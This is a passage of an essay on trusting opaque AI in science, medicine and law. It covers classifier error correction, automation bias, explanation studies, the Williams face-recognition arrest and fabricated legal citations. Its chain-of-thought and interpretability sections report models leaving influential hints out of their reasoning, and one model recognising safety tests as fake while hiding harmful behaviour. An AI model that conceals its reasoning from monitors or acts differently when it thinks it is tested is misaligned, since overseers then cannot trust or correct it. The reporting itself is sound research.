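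Researchers who do not understand an instrument can trust the people who built it, because the builders do understand it. Koskinen argues that researchers cannot trust the developers of deep networks in this way, because the developers do not fully understand the networks either. No one can therefore take informed responsibility for everything that affects the output, including any built-in value judgements. She grants that Durán and Formanek describe well how scientists use opaque programs, but she objects that a program's reliability justifies only relying on it and leaves the question of responsibility open.

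Ortmann (2025), in *Of opaque oracles*, replies that relying on an opaque system requires reliability, not trust. His counterexample is AlphaFold2, the 2020 version of the network that predicts the shapes of proteins. But he adds that trustworthy researchers must have tested the system adequately, which brings some trust back in. Both philosophers thus agree that somebody has to be answerable, but Koskinen thinks that person must know how the system works, while Ortmann thinks they must know how well it has done in proper tests.

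In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) also thinks the demand for full transparency may be unusually strict, since any conclusion from observations could turn out to be wrong. He has argued that people can take full responsibility for a system without fully understanding it, and that denying this could excuse developers from answering for their products.

The history of medicine supports this side. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. Without that explanation, manufacturers could still answer for the purity of the tablets, and researchers for their trials. Koskinen's argument still applies where nobody independent has tested the network, or where the tests cover only part of what could go wrong. A tester who measured the network's average error can answer for that measurement, but not for a value judgement she didn't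 know the network contained.

### The assumptions behind an error rate

Scorzato argues in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* that even honest, extensive tests cannot establish reliability on their own. Faulty measurements, unsuitable models and badly fitted parameters cause errors in traditional science as well as in neural networks, so in his view the two differ mainly in degree.

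His argument, like Goodman's riddle about "grue", starts from the fact that past data fit many rules that disagree about the next case. Anyone who estimates an error rate therefore has to assume something the data do not settle. Bayesian statistics does not remove the need for such an assumption, because it assigns probabilities only within a class of models that somebody has already chosen. Training a second network to flag the first one's doubtful outputs adds another set of assumptions. Scientists also cannot wait until they have tested every assumption, since Newton's laws passed every test for two centuries before physicists found cases where they fail.

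Scorzato argues that scientists can prefer models whose assumptions are few and clear enough to examine. A traditional theory has a small number of parameters, which must keep the same values wherever the theory applies, and it usually comes with a statement of where it applies. Nobody knows which details of a deep network's training matter, so a full list of its assumptions would have to include the starting weights and the training data, and no one could review such a list.

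*Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024) uses an example from Leibniz to show the danger of relying on a pattern without an explanation. Every ancient people known to the Greeks and Romans saw day and night alternate within twenty-four hours, and no number of these observations would have revealed that the pattern fails near the poles. Astronomy explains both the pattern and its exceptions. The paper calls this kind of understanding knowledge with a rationale and argues that networks generally provide only know-how, like that of a fluent speaker who cannot state the grammar. Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, similarly rejects the idea that machine learning draws conclusions from data without any theory.

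Scorzato's argument is strongest when the network is applied to cases from a new source. It is weaker when the cases form a fixed collection, such as an archive, and the researcher can check the network's answers by hand on a random sample. She then has to assume that the sample is random and the checks are correct, but she doesn't have to assume anything about what happens inside the network.

### A protein and a patient

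A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Laboratories have measured roughly 300,000 protein structures, while AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million. The main evidence for its reliability comes from a competition in which teams predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. In the 2020 competition, AlphaFold2's median score was about 92 out of 100 on a scale of how closely the predicted positions match the measured ones. The program also gives each part of a structure a confidence rating, which is useful but fallible. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (Terwilliger et al., 2024) compared predictions with new measurements and found mismatches even in some parts with very high ratings.

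Now take a network that forecasts whether a patient's breast cancer will return within ten years. The table applies each position to both cases.

| Position | Predicted protein structure | Forecast for a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Durán and Formanek | Justified for proteins like those in the blind tests | Justified if follow-up records show reliability for patients and treatments like hers |
| Duede | Harmless as a guide to experiments, in need of justification if the structure itself is the finding | In need of justification, because the doctor acts on the forecast itself |
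| Koskinen | Nobody can fully answer for how the network reached it | The same gap, and any value judgements in the forecast affect her treatment |
| Ortmann | Acceptable, because competent assessors tested the program | Acceptable only after equally convincing tests on such patients |
| Scorzato | Physics and chemistry can help check the result, but nobody can say exactly where the network will fail | The assumption that future patients resemble past ones carries most of the weight |

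Scorzato and Duede classify protein folding differently. Scorzato lists it among the uses in which somebody later verifies the network's suggestions, while Duede gives it as an example of outputs that themselves need justification. Each description fits some projects. A chemist who uses a predicted structure to choose which molecules to test learns from the experiment whether the choice was good, but a biologist who draws conclusions from a million predicted structures has no such check.

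Zakharova (2024) writes in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* that researchers mostly take AlphaFold's predictions at face value for further modelling, and experiments come much later. The 2025 version of the paper presents three claims that cannot all be true: AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, predictions alone are not scientific knowledge unless they follow from established principles, and scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque. Zakharova rejects the third and argues that knowledge can belong to science as a whole instead of to any individual scientist. This fits AlphaFold well, because science as a whole includes the blind tests and later experiments.

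The patient's forecast has much less of this support. Her doctor cannot check it now, and the outcome may take ten years to appear. If the forecast leads to stronger treatment and the cancer stays away, nobody can tell whether the forecast was wrong or the treatment worked. The network's reliability is also harder to determine for one person, because she belongs to many groups and the network may be right more often in some than in others. Philosophers call this the generality problem for reliabilism.

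Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, discuss a forecast of this kind and conclude that a doctor who believes it does not know that it is true, even if the system is reliable and the forecast is correct. The system could have malfunctioned without his noticing, so in their view his belief is true partly by luck. This is a high standard for knowledge, since a doctor often cannot notice a laboratory's mistake in a blood test either. But a laboratory can check a blood test by repeating it the next day, and there is no such quick check for a forecast about the next ten years.

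### Counting with a classifier

Historians, literary scholars and social scientists increasingly have more material than they can read or look through. *Automatic Image Content Extraction* (Männistö, Seker and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers who code photographs by hand usually manage 400 to 1,000, while one study with a pretrained network covered 450,000 historical images.

Suppose a historian has 10,000 letters sent to a newspaper during a strike and wants to study threats of violence. If she uses a network to find letters that may contain threats and then reads each one, the network's opacity matters little, because her own reading justifies what she writes about each letter. But she doesn't read the letters the network missed, so if she claims that threats were rare, or more common than in letters to another newspaper, her argument depends on the network's error rate.

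If 1,000 of 10,000 letters contain a threat and the classifier labels 90 per cent of each group correctly, it flags 900 threatening letters and 900 harmless ones. The measured share of threatening letters is then 18 per cent, almost twice the true share of 10 per cent.

The historian can work backwards from 18 to 10. Let p be the true share, m the measured share, a the accuracy on members of the category and b the accuracy on non-members. The flagged texts consist of correctly flagged members and wrongly flagged non-members, so

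m = a × p + (1 − b) × (1 − p)

Collecting the terms that contain p gives m = (1 − b) + p × (a + b − 1), and therefore

p = (m + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

With the numbers above, p = (0.18 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.08 / 0.80 = 0.10. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The formula fails if a + b equals 1, because the classifier then flags members and non-members at the same rate, so its flags contain no information about membership.

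The correction depends on accurate values of a and b. If the historian believes that b is 88 per cent when it is 90, the formula gives 7.7 per cent instead of 10. She also cannot safely use values from someone else's archive, since a classifier may be better at recognising harmless letters in one collection than in another.

Comparisons between groups can go wrong even if the average accuracy is known exactly. Suppose a second newspaper also received 10,000 letters, of which 10 per cent contain threats. The classifier finds 90 per cent of the threats in both collections, but it is right about 95 per cent of the harmless letters to the first newspaper and only 85 per cent of those to the second, perhaps because the second newspaper's readers wrote more bluntly. The measured shares are

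- first newspaper: 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 13.5 per cent
- second newspaper: 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.90 = 22.5 per cent

The historian finds a difference of 9 points where there is none. With this many letters, the difference would easily pass a standard significance test, because such tests account for chance variation in which letters arrived but not for a classifier that makes more errors on one group. Collecting more letters would make her more confident in the false result.

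Correcting both figures with the average value of b, 90 per cent, makes things worse. The formula then gives 4.4 per cent for the first newspaper and 15.6 per cent for the second, a difference of more than 11 points. She has to measure accuracy separately for each group she wants to compare.

Classifier errors can also hide real differences. If a classifier is 90 per cent accurate in every category and the true shares in two groups are 10 and 20 per cent, the measured shares are 18 and 26 per cent, so a difference of 10 points shrinks to 8.

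### Corrections from a random sample

Statisticians have developed methods that correct such results without a separate estimate of a and b. The researcher labels a random sample of the texts by hand, then uses it to estimate how much the classifier's labels distort the result.

If the historian reads 500 of the first 10,000 letters, her sample will contain about 50 threats, and the classifier will have flagged about 90 of the 500. It overcounts by 40 in 500, or 8 points. Subtracting these from the 18 per cent for the whole collection leaves 10. This is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in a 2023 article of that name. Let f be 1 if the classifier flags a letter and y be 1 if the reader finds a threat. The estimate is

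p = (average of f over all letters) − (average of f − y over the hand-labelled letters)

The method also provides a margin of error that includes the uncertainty from the small sample. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied it to AlphaFold. They combined many predicted structures with a smaller number of laboratory results to estimate whether a common chemical modification occurs more often in parts of proteins that have no fixed shape. The biologist with a million predicted structures can therefore use this method, provided the laboratory results come from a representative sample of the proteins.

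Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a related method called design-based supervised learning for the regressions that social scientists run on labelled texts. It first uses the hand labels to learn what a flag is worth. In the historian's collection, half the flagged letters contain a threat, as do 1.2 per cent of the others, so each letter gets a provisional value g of 0.5 or 0.012. The method then corrects the values of the letters that she has read:

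corrected value = g + (r/π) × (y − g)

Here r is 1 for a letter in the sample and 0 for any other, and π is the probability that the letter is sampled. With 500 letters out of 10,000, π is 0.05, so each correction counts twenty times, once for the letter itself and nineteen times for letters nobody read. Individual corrected values can look absurd, such as 10.5 for a flagged letter with a real threat, but they are right on average. The researcher then uses the corrected values in place of the labels in her regression.

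Neither method assumes that the classifier is accurate or that anyone understands it. Design-based supervised learning assumes that the researcher chose the hand-labelled texts at random with known probabilities, that every text could have been chosen, and that the hand labels are correct. Prediction-powered inference in its basic form assumes that the hand-labelled texts and the rest come from the same source. A researcher who labels only the texts that look interesting violates both methods' assumptions, however many texts she labels.

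A study of this design meets most of the philosophers' demands without making the network less opaque. The random sample justifies the finding independently of the network, as Duede requires. The people who drew the sample and read the letters can answer for their work, which restores much of what Koskinen finds missing. The assumptions are few enough to examine, as Scorzato asks. But this holds only for averages and other summaries. The correction does not identify which of the 1,800 flagged letters are harmless, and the patient could not learn from a similar correction whether her own forecast is wrong.

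The classifier may add little to the 500 hand labels. The historian could estimate the share of threats from the hand labels alone with a standard error, the typical distance from the truth due to chance, of about 1.3 percentage points. The simple subtraction has a standard error of about 1.4, so the classifier doesn't help with that method. Weighting the flags by how informative they are, as design-based supervised learning does, lowers the standard error to about 1.1, roughly what she would get from reading 800 letters without a classifier. If she compares the two newspapers using 250 hand-labelled letters from each, her margin of error is about 4 points either way, which is small enough to reject the false difference of 9 points but too large to detect a real difference of 2 or 3.

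### Language models as annotators

A researcher can now describe a category to a language model in a sentence or two and get a label for every text, without training a classifier. This saves a lot of work, but she has to choose a model, the wording of the instructions and various settings, and each choice can change the labels.

Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such choices change a study's conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies with 18 language models, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 plausible hypotheses with the models' labels and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. A conclusion counted as wrong if, for example, the model's labels showed an effect that was absent from the human labels, missed one that was present, or reversed its direction. Conclusions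 were wrong for about a third of the hypotheses with the best models and about half with small models.

The hypotheses were not a sample of published findings, so these figures do not imply that a third of published findings based on language models are false. The comparison also treats the human labels as correct, although a different team of people might have reached different conclusions too. Better models made fewer mistakes, and models have improved since. But Baumann and colleagues found that even very accurate models sometimes led to wrong conclusions, mostly where the effect was small or close to the threshold for statistical significance. As with the two newspapers, a few points of uneven accuracy are enough to create or hide a small difference.

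Baumann and colleagues were disappointed by statistical corrections, which reduced false findings but missed more real effects. The corrections miss effects because they rely on a small number of hand labels, which makes estimates less precise, as the margin of 4 points for the newspapers illustrates. A researcher who would rather miss an effect than report a false one may still use them. The hand labels were valuable for avoiding false findings and for choosing a model.

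The study also found that a researcher can easily and deliberately make almost any result look statistically significant by using a few models and a handful of reworded instructions. Researchers can avoid suspicion of doing this by committing to a model and instructions before they see how these affect the result.

The past successes of Goldman's espresso machine support its next result only if it is still the same machine. This condition may fail for commercial models. Männistö and colleagues cite a warning that the models behind commercial image recognition services may change over time, which makes studies hard to repeat. If a company replaces its model halfway through the historian's project, the error rate from her sample applies only to the letters labelled before the change.

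### When there is no single correct label

All these corrections treat the hand label as the truth. Many humanists object that a text may have no single correct label for categories such as irony, nostalgia or threat. For example, a striking worker might write to a newspaper editor, "You will be sorry when winter comes." One reader takes this as a threat, and another as a prediction that the newspaper will lose its subscribers. Both may know the period well, and a third reader who agreed with one of them would not make the other wrong.

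Researchers who count things in texts and pictures have traditionally kept to manifest content, which is what the material openly contains, and left implied meaning to interpretation. According to Männistö and colleagues, this restriction separates quantitative content analysis from most other methods. Researchers can now easily go beyond manifest content without noticing, because a language model returns a label for irony just as it does for the word "strike".

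Disagreement between readers changes what an error rate measures. Suppose competent readers all agree on 800 letters out of 1,000 and split 70 to 30 on each of the other 200. A model that always gives the majority's answer will differ from a randomly chosen reader on 60 letters on average, so a researcher who treats that reader's labels as the truth will report an error rate of about 6 per cent. No model could do better. A second randomly chosen reader would differ from the first on 84 letters on average, or 8.4 per cent, and would seem less accurate than the model, although nobody has made a mistake on the disputed letters. The model has the lower "error rate" because it never gives the minority's answer, which in a literary study may be the more interesting one.

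In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) argues that developers should keep such disagreement in their data instead of reducing it to one answer. For the historian, this means having several people label the same random sample and publishing their separate labels with the instructions they followed. The error rate then measures how often the model's labels differ from a particular reader's, and a corrected share estimates what that reader would have found by reading every letter. Such an estimate is still useful. If one reader's labels put threats at 10 per cent of the letters and another's at 16, the historian can report both. Her comparison of the newspapers doesn't depend on who is right about winter if both readers' labels show more threats in the second one. If their labels give opposite results, the comparison depends on what counts as a threat, and she has to argue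 for a definition.

Even so, part of the objection still holds. A literary scholar often does not know at the start which categories matter, and revises them as she reads. Once she changes her definition of a threat, the existing hand labels no longer match it, and she has to label a sample again before she can trust the count.

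## Do explanations and human review catch the errors?

The historian can correct her totals without knowing which letters the classifier got wrong, but a patient needs to know whether her own result is wrong. To catch errors in individual cases, institutions usually rely on an explanation of the output, a human reviewer, or both. A reviewer who sees only a score of 0.83 has little to examine, and an explanation helps only if someone reads it critically.

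### What each kind of explanation can show

Most explanations of a deep network's output are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method, or the network itself, produces them after the output. For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which colours the pixels that most influenced the result. The basic method computes how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly, using the same calculus as training but with pixels in place of weights. A dermatologist can see from the map whether the network responded to the mole or to the ruler beside it, but not which feature of the mole mattered. If the mole's edge is brightly coloured, the network may have treated it as ragged and so probably melanoma, or as smooth and so probably harmless.

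The map can also omit features that mattered. Suppose the ruler and the ragged edge are each enough to push the score to its maximum. Changing only one of them then doesn't change the score, so a method that changes one feature at a time marks both as unimportant.

Another approach is to approximate the network with a simple formula. LIME, a widely used method, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, records the network's output for each, and fits the formula to these results. If the network scores loan applicants, the formula for one applicant might show that, for people much like her, each extra 1,000 dollars of income adds 2 points and each extra 1,000 dollars of debt subtracts 4. The formula can be accurate for her but wrong for someone with ten times her income, because a deep network's score need not change with income at the same rate for everyone.

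A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result, such as "if your income had been 5,000 dollars higher, you would have got the loan". The bank can check this by running the altered application through the network, and the applicant can act on it. But many such explanations can be true of the same decision. In this example, 2,500 dollars less debt would also have been enough, and a different postcode might have been too. A bank that mentions only income has told the truth but may have hidden the input the applicant had most reason to contest.

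An explanation is plausible if its reasons make sense to the reader, and faithful if those reasons led to the output. It can easily be one without the other. A doctor who sees a highlighted patch of lung may supply a medical reason herself, regardless of what the network was responding to. Asking users which explanations they like doesn't show which ones are faithful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment with 118 people in which counterfactual images did better than LIME and a saliency method on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants were not medical experts, and more trust is an improvement only if the network is reliable.

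### Rudin's case for simpler models

The computer scientist Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts and hospitals should avoid post-hoc explanations by using interpretable models, which a person can follow from input to output. If a simple model used to explain a network matched it on every input, it could replace the network. If it matches in only 90 per cent of cases, in the other 10 per cent it explains a decision that the network did not make.

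Even when a simple model built to explain a system matches its outputs, it may reach them in a different way. In US court records, race is correlated with age and with the number of past arrests. A simple model that uses race can therefore closely match a risk score that uses only age and past arrests, and anyone who took the simple model for an explanation would wrongly conclude that the score uses race.

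Rudin's alternative for predicting rearrest is a list of three rules that use age, sex and the number of past offences. On the Broward County data it is about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant can apply the list by hand and check whether the court has recorded the right number of offences. She proposes that nobody should use a black box, a model people cannot see into, for decisions that deeply affect lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey she co-wrote, predicts that black boxes would rarely if ever be used for these decisions under such a rule.

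Rudin argues that the trade-off many engineers assume between interpretability and accuracy is a myth. The evidence largely supports her for tables of meaningful columns, such as age and income. Many different models often do about equally well on such data, so there is a good chance that one of them is simple. The case is weaker for photographs and text. Nobody has written a short list of rules that detects melanomas from pixels. Rudin and her colleagues have built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, but a deep network still computes the similarity, and it may rate two patches as similar for reasons a person can't see.

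Her rule also needs a definition of "similar accuracy". If a network finds 90 of 100 melanomas and a simple checklist finds 85, a hospital has to decide whether being able to understand how the checklist reaches its result justifies missing five more melanomas.

People may overlook a model's errors even when they understand how it works. *Interpretable Machine Learning* mentions experiments by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who had people predict the prices of New York flats with the help of a simple model. Participants who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, perhaps because the extra detail distracted them.

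### Clinicians and a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states, in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each saw two patients without a model's prediction, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also got explanations based on the image.

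Without a model, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with explanations. The difference of about 2 points that explanations made with the biased model could easily be chance, since the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The study can't rule out that the explanations undid more than half of the damage, but they are very unlikely to have undone all of it. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* quotes Jabbour's view that the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates.

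The systematic review of medical imaging describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time working alone, 87.7 per cent with a model's prediction and 88.5 per cent when they also saw a saliency map. The gain from adding the saliency map was not statistically significant.

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard contrary evidence. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to overlook a problem that the machine did not flag. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, takes its clearest estimate from a study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms after seeing suggested grades that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.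 When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct grades fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

These figures show that experience reduces the effect without removing it. They don't predict what happens in a clinic, because radiologists wouldn't keep a product that was wrong 30 per cent of the time.

### Explanations from language models

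A language model can give reasons in ordinary medical language, which should be easier to check than a coloured map. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They had 101 US radiologists each diagnose the same 20 cases from a short description and a scan. A control group worked alone, and the others got advice in one of three formats from GPT-4, by then an old model.

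| Format of the advice | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the control group | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (not significant) | 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

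Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The last column doesn't support this, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw hardly any. Part of the gain may have come from better advice, since the model was right more often when it reasoned step by step. A regression that allowed for this still favoured the step-by-step format, but the researchers found no significant benefit when they looked only at cases that the model got right in every format or wrong in every format. The model made only four errors in the step-by-step format, so the estimate of how radiologists respond to errors is rough.

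Doctors deferred most to the list of five diagnoses, which resembles the way they are supposed to reason. A familiar format can evidently make wrong advice more convincing.

Laboratory tasks may exaggerate the problem. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 trial with real patients, compared notes by physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment with notes by physicians who had not. A classifier could hardly tell them apart. This is good evidence that the physicians were not copying the chatbot, but it doesn't show what they would have done if the assessment had been badly wrong.

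### Does the person add anything?

A doctor working with a model can do worse than the model alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76 per cent and those without one scored 74, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In the same year, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve on the person's results when the person was better than the AI, but it tended to produce worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better.

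Simple arithmetic shows how a reviewer can make things worse. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right in a share a of cases. The reviewer overturns a share c of its wrong answers and a share d of its right ones. Then

accuracy after review = a × (1 − d) + (1 − a) × c

If a model is right 95 per cent of the time, 1,000 cases contain 50 errors. A reviewer who overturns 60 per cent of the wrong answers corrects 30 of them. If she also overturns 4 per cent of the right answers, she adds 38 new errors, and accuracy falls to 94.2 per cent. If she overturns only 1 per cent of the right answers, accuracy rises to about 97 per cent.

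Suppose a model is right a fraction a of the time, and a reviewer corrects a fraction c of its errors but also changes a fraction d of its right answers to wrong ones. Review then improves accuracy only if c/d is greater than a/(1 − a), which is 3 for a model that is right 75 per cent of the time, 19 at 95 per cent and 99 at 99 per cent. Reviewers therefore have to be more selective when the model is more accurate. An explanation helps if it leads reviewers to correct more additional errors than they introduce, so a study that reports only how much people trust or like the explanation does not show whether it helps.

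Later trials are somewhat more encouraging than the one from 2024. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study from 2026, cites a trial that found a modest improvement and recent work suggesting that physicians gain more when they are trained in AI or when the model is part of a collaborative workflow. But *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians who used an advanced language model still showed significant automation bias.

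### Is the written reasoning the real reasoning?

Many recent language models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. To test whether this text reveals what influenced the answer, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints in about 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39 per cent.

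Other tests from that period had better results. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length before answering, wrote substantially more faithful chains of thought than models without that training. The comparison covered only one kind of hint.

Readers who see only a model's answer can also miss information that appears in its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the reasoning of open-weight models with the answers they then gave. In 55.4 per cent of cases, the reasoning mentioned a hint the model had been given, but the answer did not.

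*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that these tests set the wrong standard, since reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A doctor explaining a diagnosis also leaves out much of what influenced her, and her account isn't necessarily false. This is a fair criticism of treating every omission as deception, but an incomplete explanation may not help a reviewer much if it omits the influence that made the answer wrong.

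The test with hints is also limited because the researchers know what to look for, while a hospital reviewer doesn't know which irrelevant detail may have swayed the model. *Lie to Me* describes research finding that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it leaves out key factors. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor.

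A model's written reasoning can still be useful as an argument, even if it is a poor record of how the model reached its answer. If a model writes that a shadow on a scan can't be a tumour because it disappeared after antibiotics, a radiologist can check the earlier scans and judge whether the conclusion follows. She doesn't need to know whether this consideration produced the answer. The text is much less useful when nobody can check the steps independently, as with a forecast of how a patient will be in ten years.

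### Reading a model's internal states

Researchers can also study the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a way to turn some of these numbers into words. Anthropic published the paper in July 2026 and tested the method on its own models.

At each layer, a language model has a list of numbers, h, that represents what it has computed so far. The researchers calculate how a small change in h would alter the list at the last layer, from which the model derives its next token, both at the same point in the text and at later points. They average this effect over a thousand texts:

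J = average of (change in the last layer's list ÷ change in h)

J is a large table of such effects, one for each pair of numbers in the two lists. Multiplying h by J and converting the result as the model does at its last layer gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that h would, on average, make the model more likely to produce. The averaging separates a general tendency to mention something from what the model is about to write in one particular text.

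These words often name things that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. The method showed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had registered a bug in code it was reading and, in another case, that a set of search results was a prompt injection, which is text planted to hijack a model. In some safety tests, the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared, which suggests that the model had recognised the situation as a test. When the researchers removed these representations, previously hidden harmful behaviour sometimes appeared. Removing a representation provides stronger evidence than a saliency map because it shows that the representation affected the model's behaviour.

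The method could give reviewers a check that doesn't depend on the model's own account, but Gurnee and colleagues describe it as imperfect and incomplete. Apart from some extensions, it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable. Most of what the model represents lies outside the part that the method reads. When that part was suppressed, the model could still write fluently and make many routine inferences, so an error can arise without any word that reveals it. Finding "bug" among the words is a good reason to look for a bug, but its absence is little reassurance. The experiments also don't measure whether a doctor or a lawyer who saw the words would catch more mistakes.

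The paper compares this part of the model to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think underlies conscious thought. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) discusses that comparison. A reviewer can use the method without deciding whether the comparison is right.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018 a man stole several watches from a shop in Detroit. A state police analyst ran a blurred still from the security video through face recognition software, and the search returned an old driving licence photo of Robert Williams. According to the report sent to Detroit police, the match was only a lead and not grounds for an arrest. The police then showed a line-up of six photos, including the one of Williams, to a security contractor who had seen the thief only on the video. She picked Williams. A magistrate approved a warrant,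 and in January 2020 officers arrested Williams in front of his wife and daughters. They held him for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

An analyst, a detective, a witness and a magistrate could each have stopped the mistake. Their checks failed because they were not independent of the software's match. The software had picked Williams out of a huge collection because his photo resembled the man in the video. Anyone who then compared six photos with the same video was likely to pick him too, so the line-up mostly repeated the software's match. Checking where Williams was at the time of the theft would have been an independent test.

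Detroit settled with Williams in 2024. It paid him $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest people based on a face match alone, or on a match followed only by a line-up.

### Citations that nobody looked up

A lawyer can check in minutes whether a court decision supplied by a chatbot exists. Even so, in 2023 a federal judge fined two New York lawyers 5,000 dollars for filing invented cases, and many others have made the same mistake since. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that it contained about 712 decisions in late December 2025, some 90 per cent of them from that year. By 12 October 2026 it contained 2,184, 1,492 of them from the United States,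 according to Vaquill, a legal technology vendor. *3 Strategies To Reduce AI Sycophancy In Legal Work* (Ott, 2026) also puts the count above 2,000.

The total is still growing, but the problem may no longer be getting worse. Research reported in Keckley's *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (2026) found that the number of new cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. In Canada, decisions rose from 104 in 2025 to 146 in the first nine months of 2026, according to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026). These counts cover only inventions that somebody caught, and nobody knows how many filings contain undetected ones.

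Sanctions vary widely. In Canada, where people without a lawyer account for 83 per cent of the cases, 77 per cent of cases ended with a warning or no recorded sanction. US courts have been harsher with lawyers. Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?* reports that a federal appeals court fined two lawyers 15,000 dollars each over more than two dozen false citations and misstatements. A judge in Kansas fined four lawyers a total of 12,000 dollars because one had used ChatGPT and the other three had signed the results without checking them.

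One of the most severe sanctions came in a trademark dispute in New York. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that 14 of the 60 cases in a lawyer's brief did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, and he filed more false ones while the court was considering sanctions. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment, so his client lost the case. In October the judge ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

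A lawyer in Louisiana also used a chatbot to check a chatbot's work. After a clerk found false quotations in his draft, he asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The judge found seven invented or misrepresented quotations, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

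Products made for lawyers reduce the problem without solving it. A 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found that legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering still gave false information 17 to 33 per cent of the time.

Lack of time and colleagues probably explains part of this. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society analysed 114 cases involving lawyers and found that they came overwhelmingly from solo practices and small firms. In 2025 two US federal judges also issued rulings with AI errors they had failed to catch, and Charlotin lists a Quebec arbitration award that a court annulled because the award relied on decisions that didn't exist.

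The courts eventually caught these errors, often because opposing lawyers looked up the citations. An opposing lawyer has access to the same sources, a strong motive to find mistakes and no reason to trust the brief. Few patients or benefit claimants have anyone like this to check for errors in their cases.

### When the reviewer takes the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, its human operators can take the blame even though they had little control over what happened. Blaming them protects the technology and its makers, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

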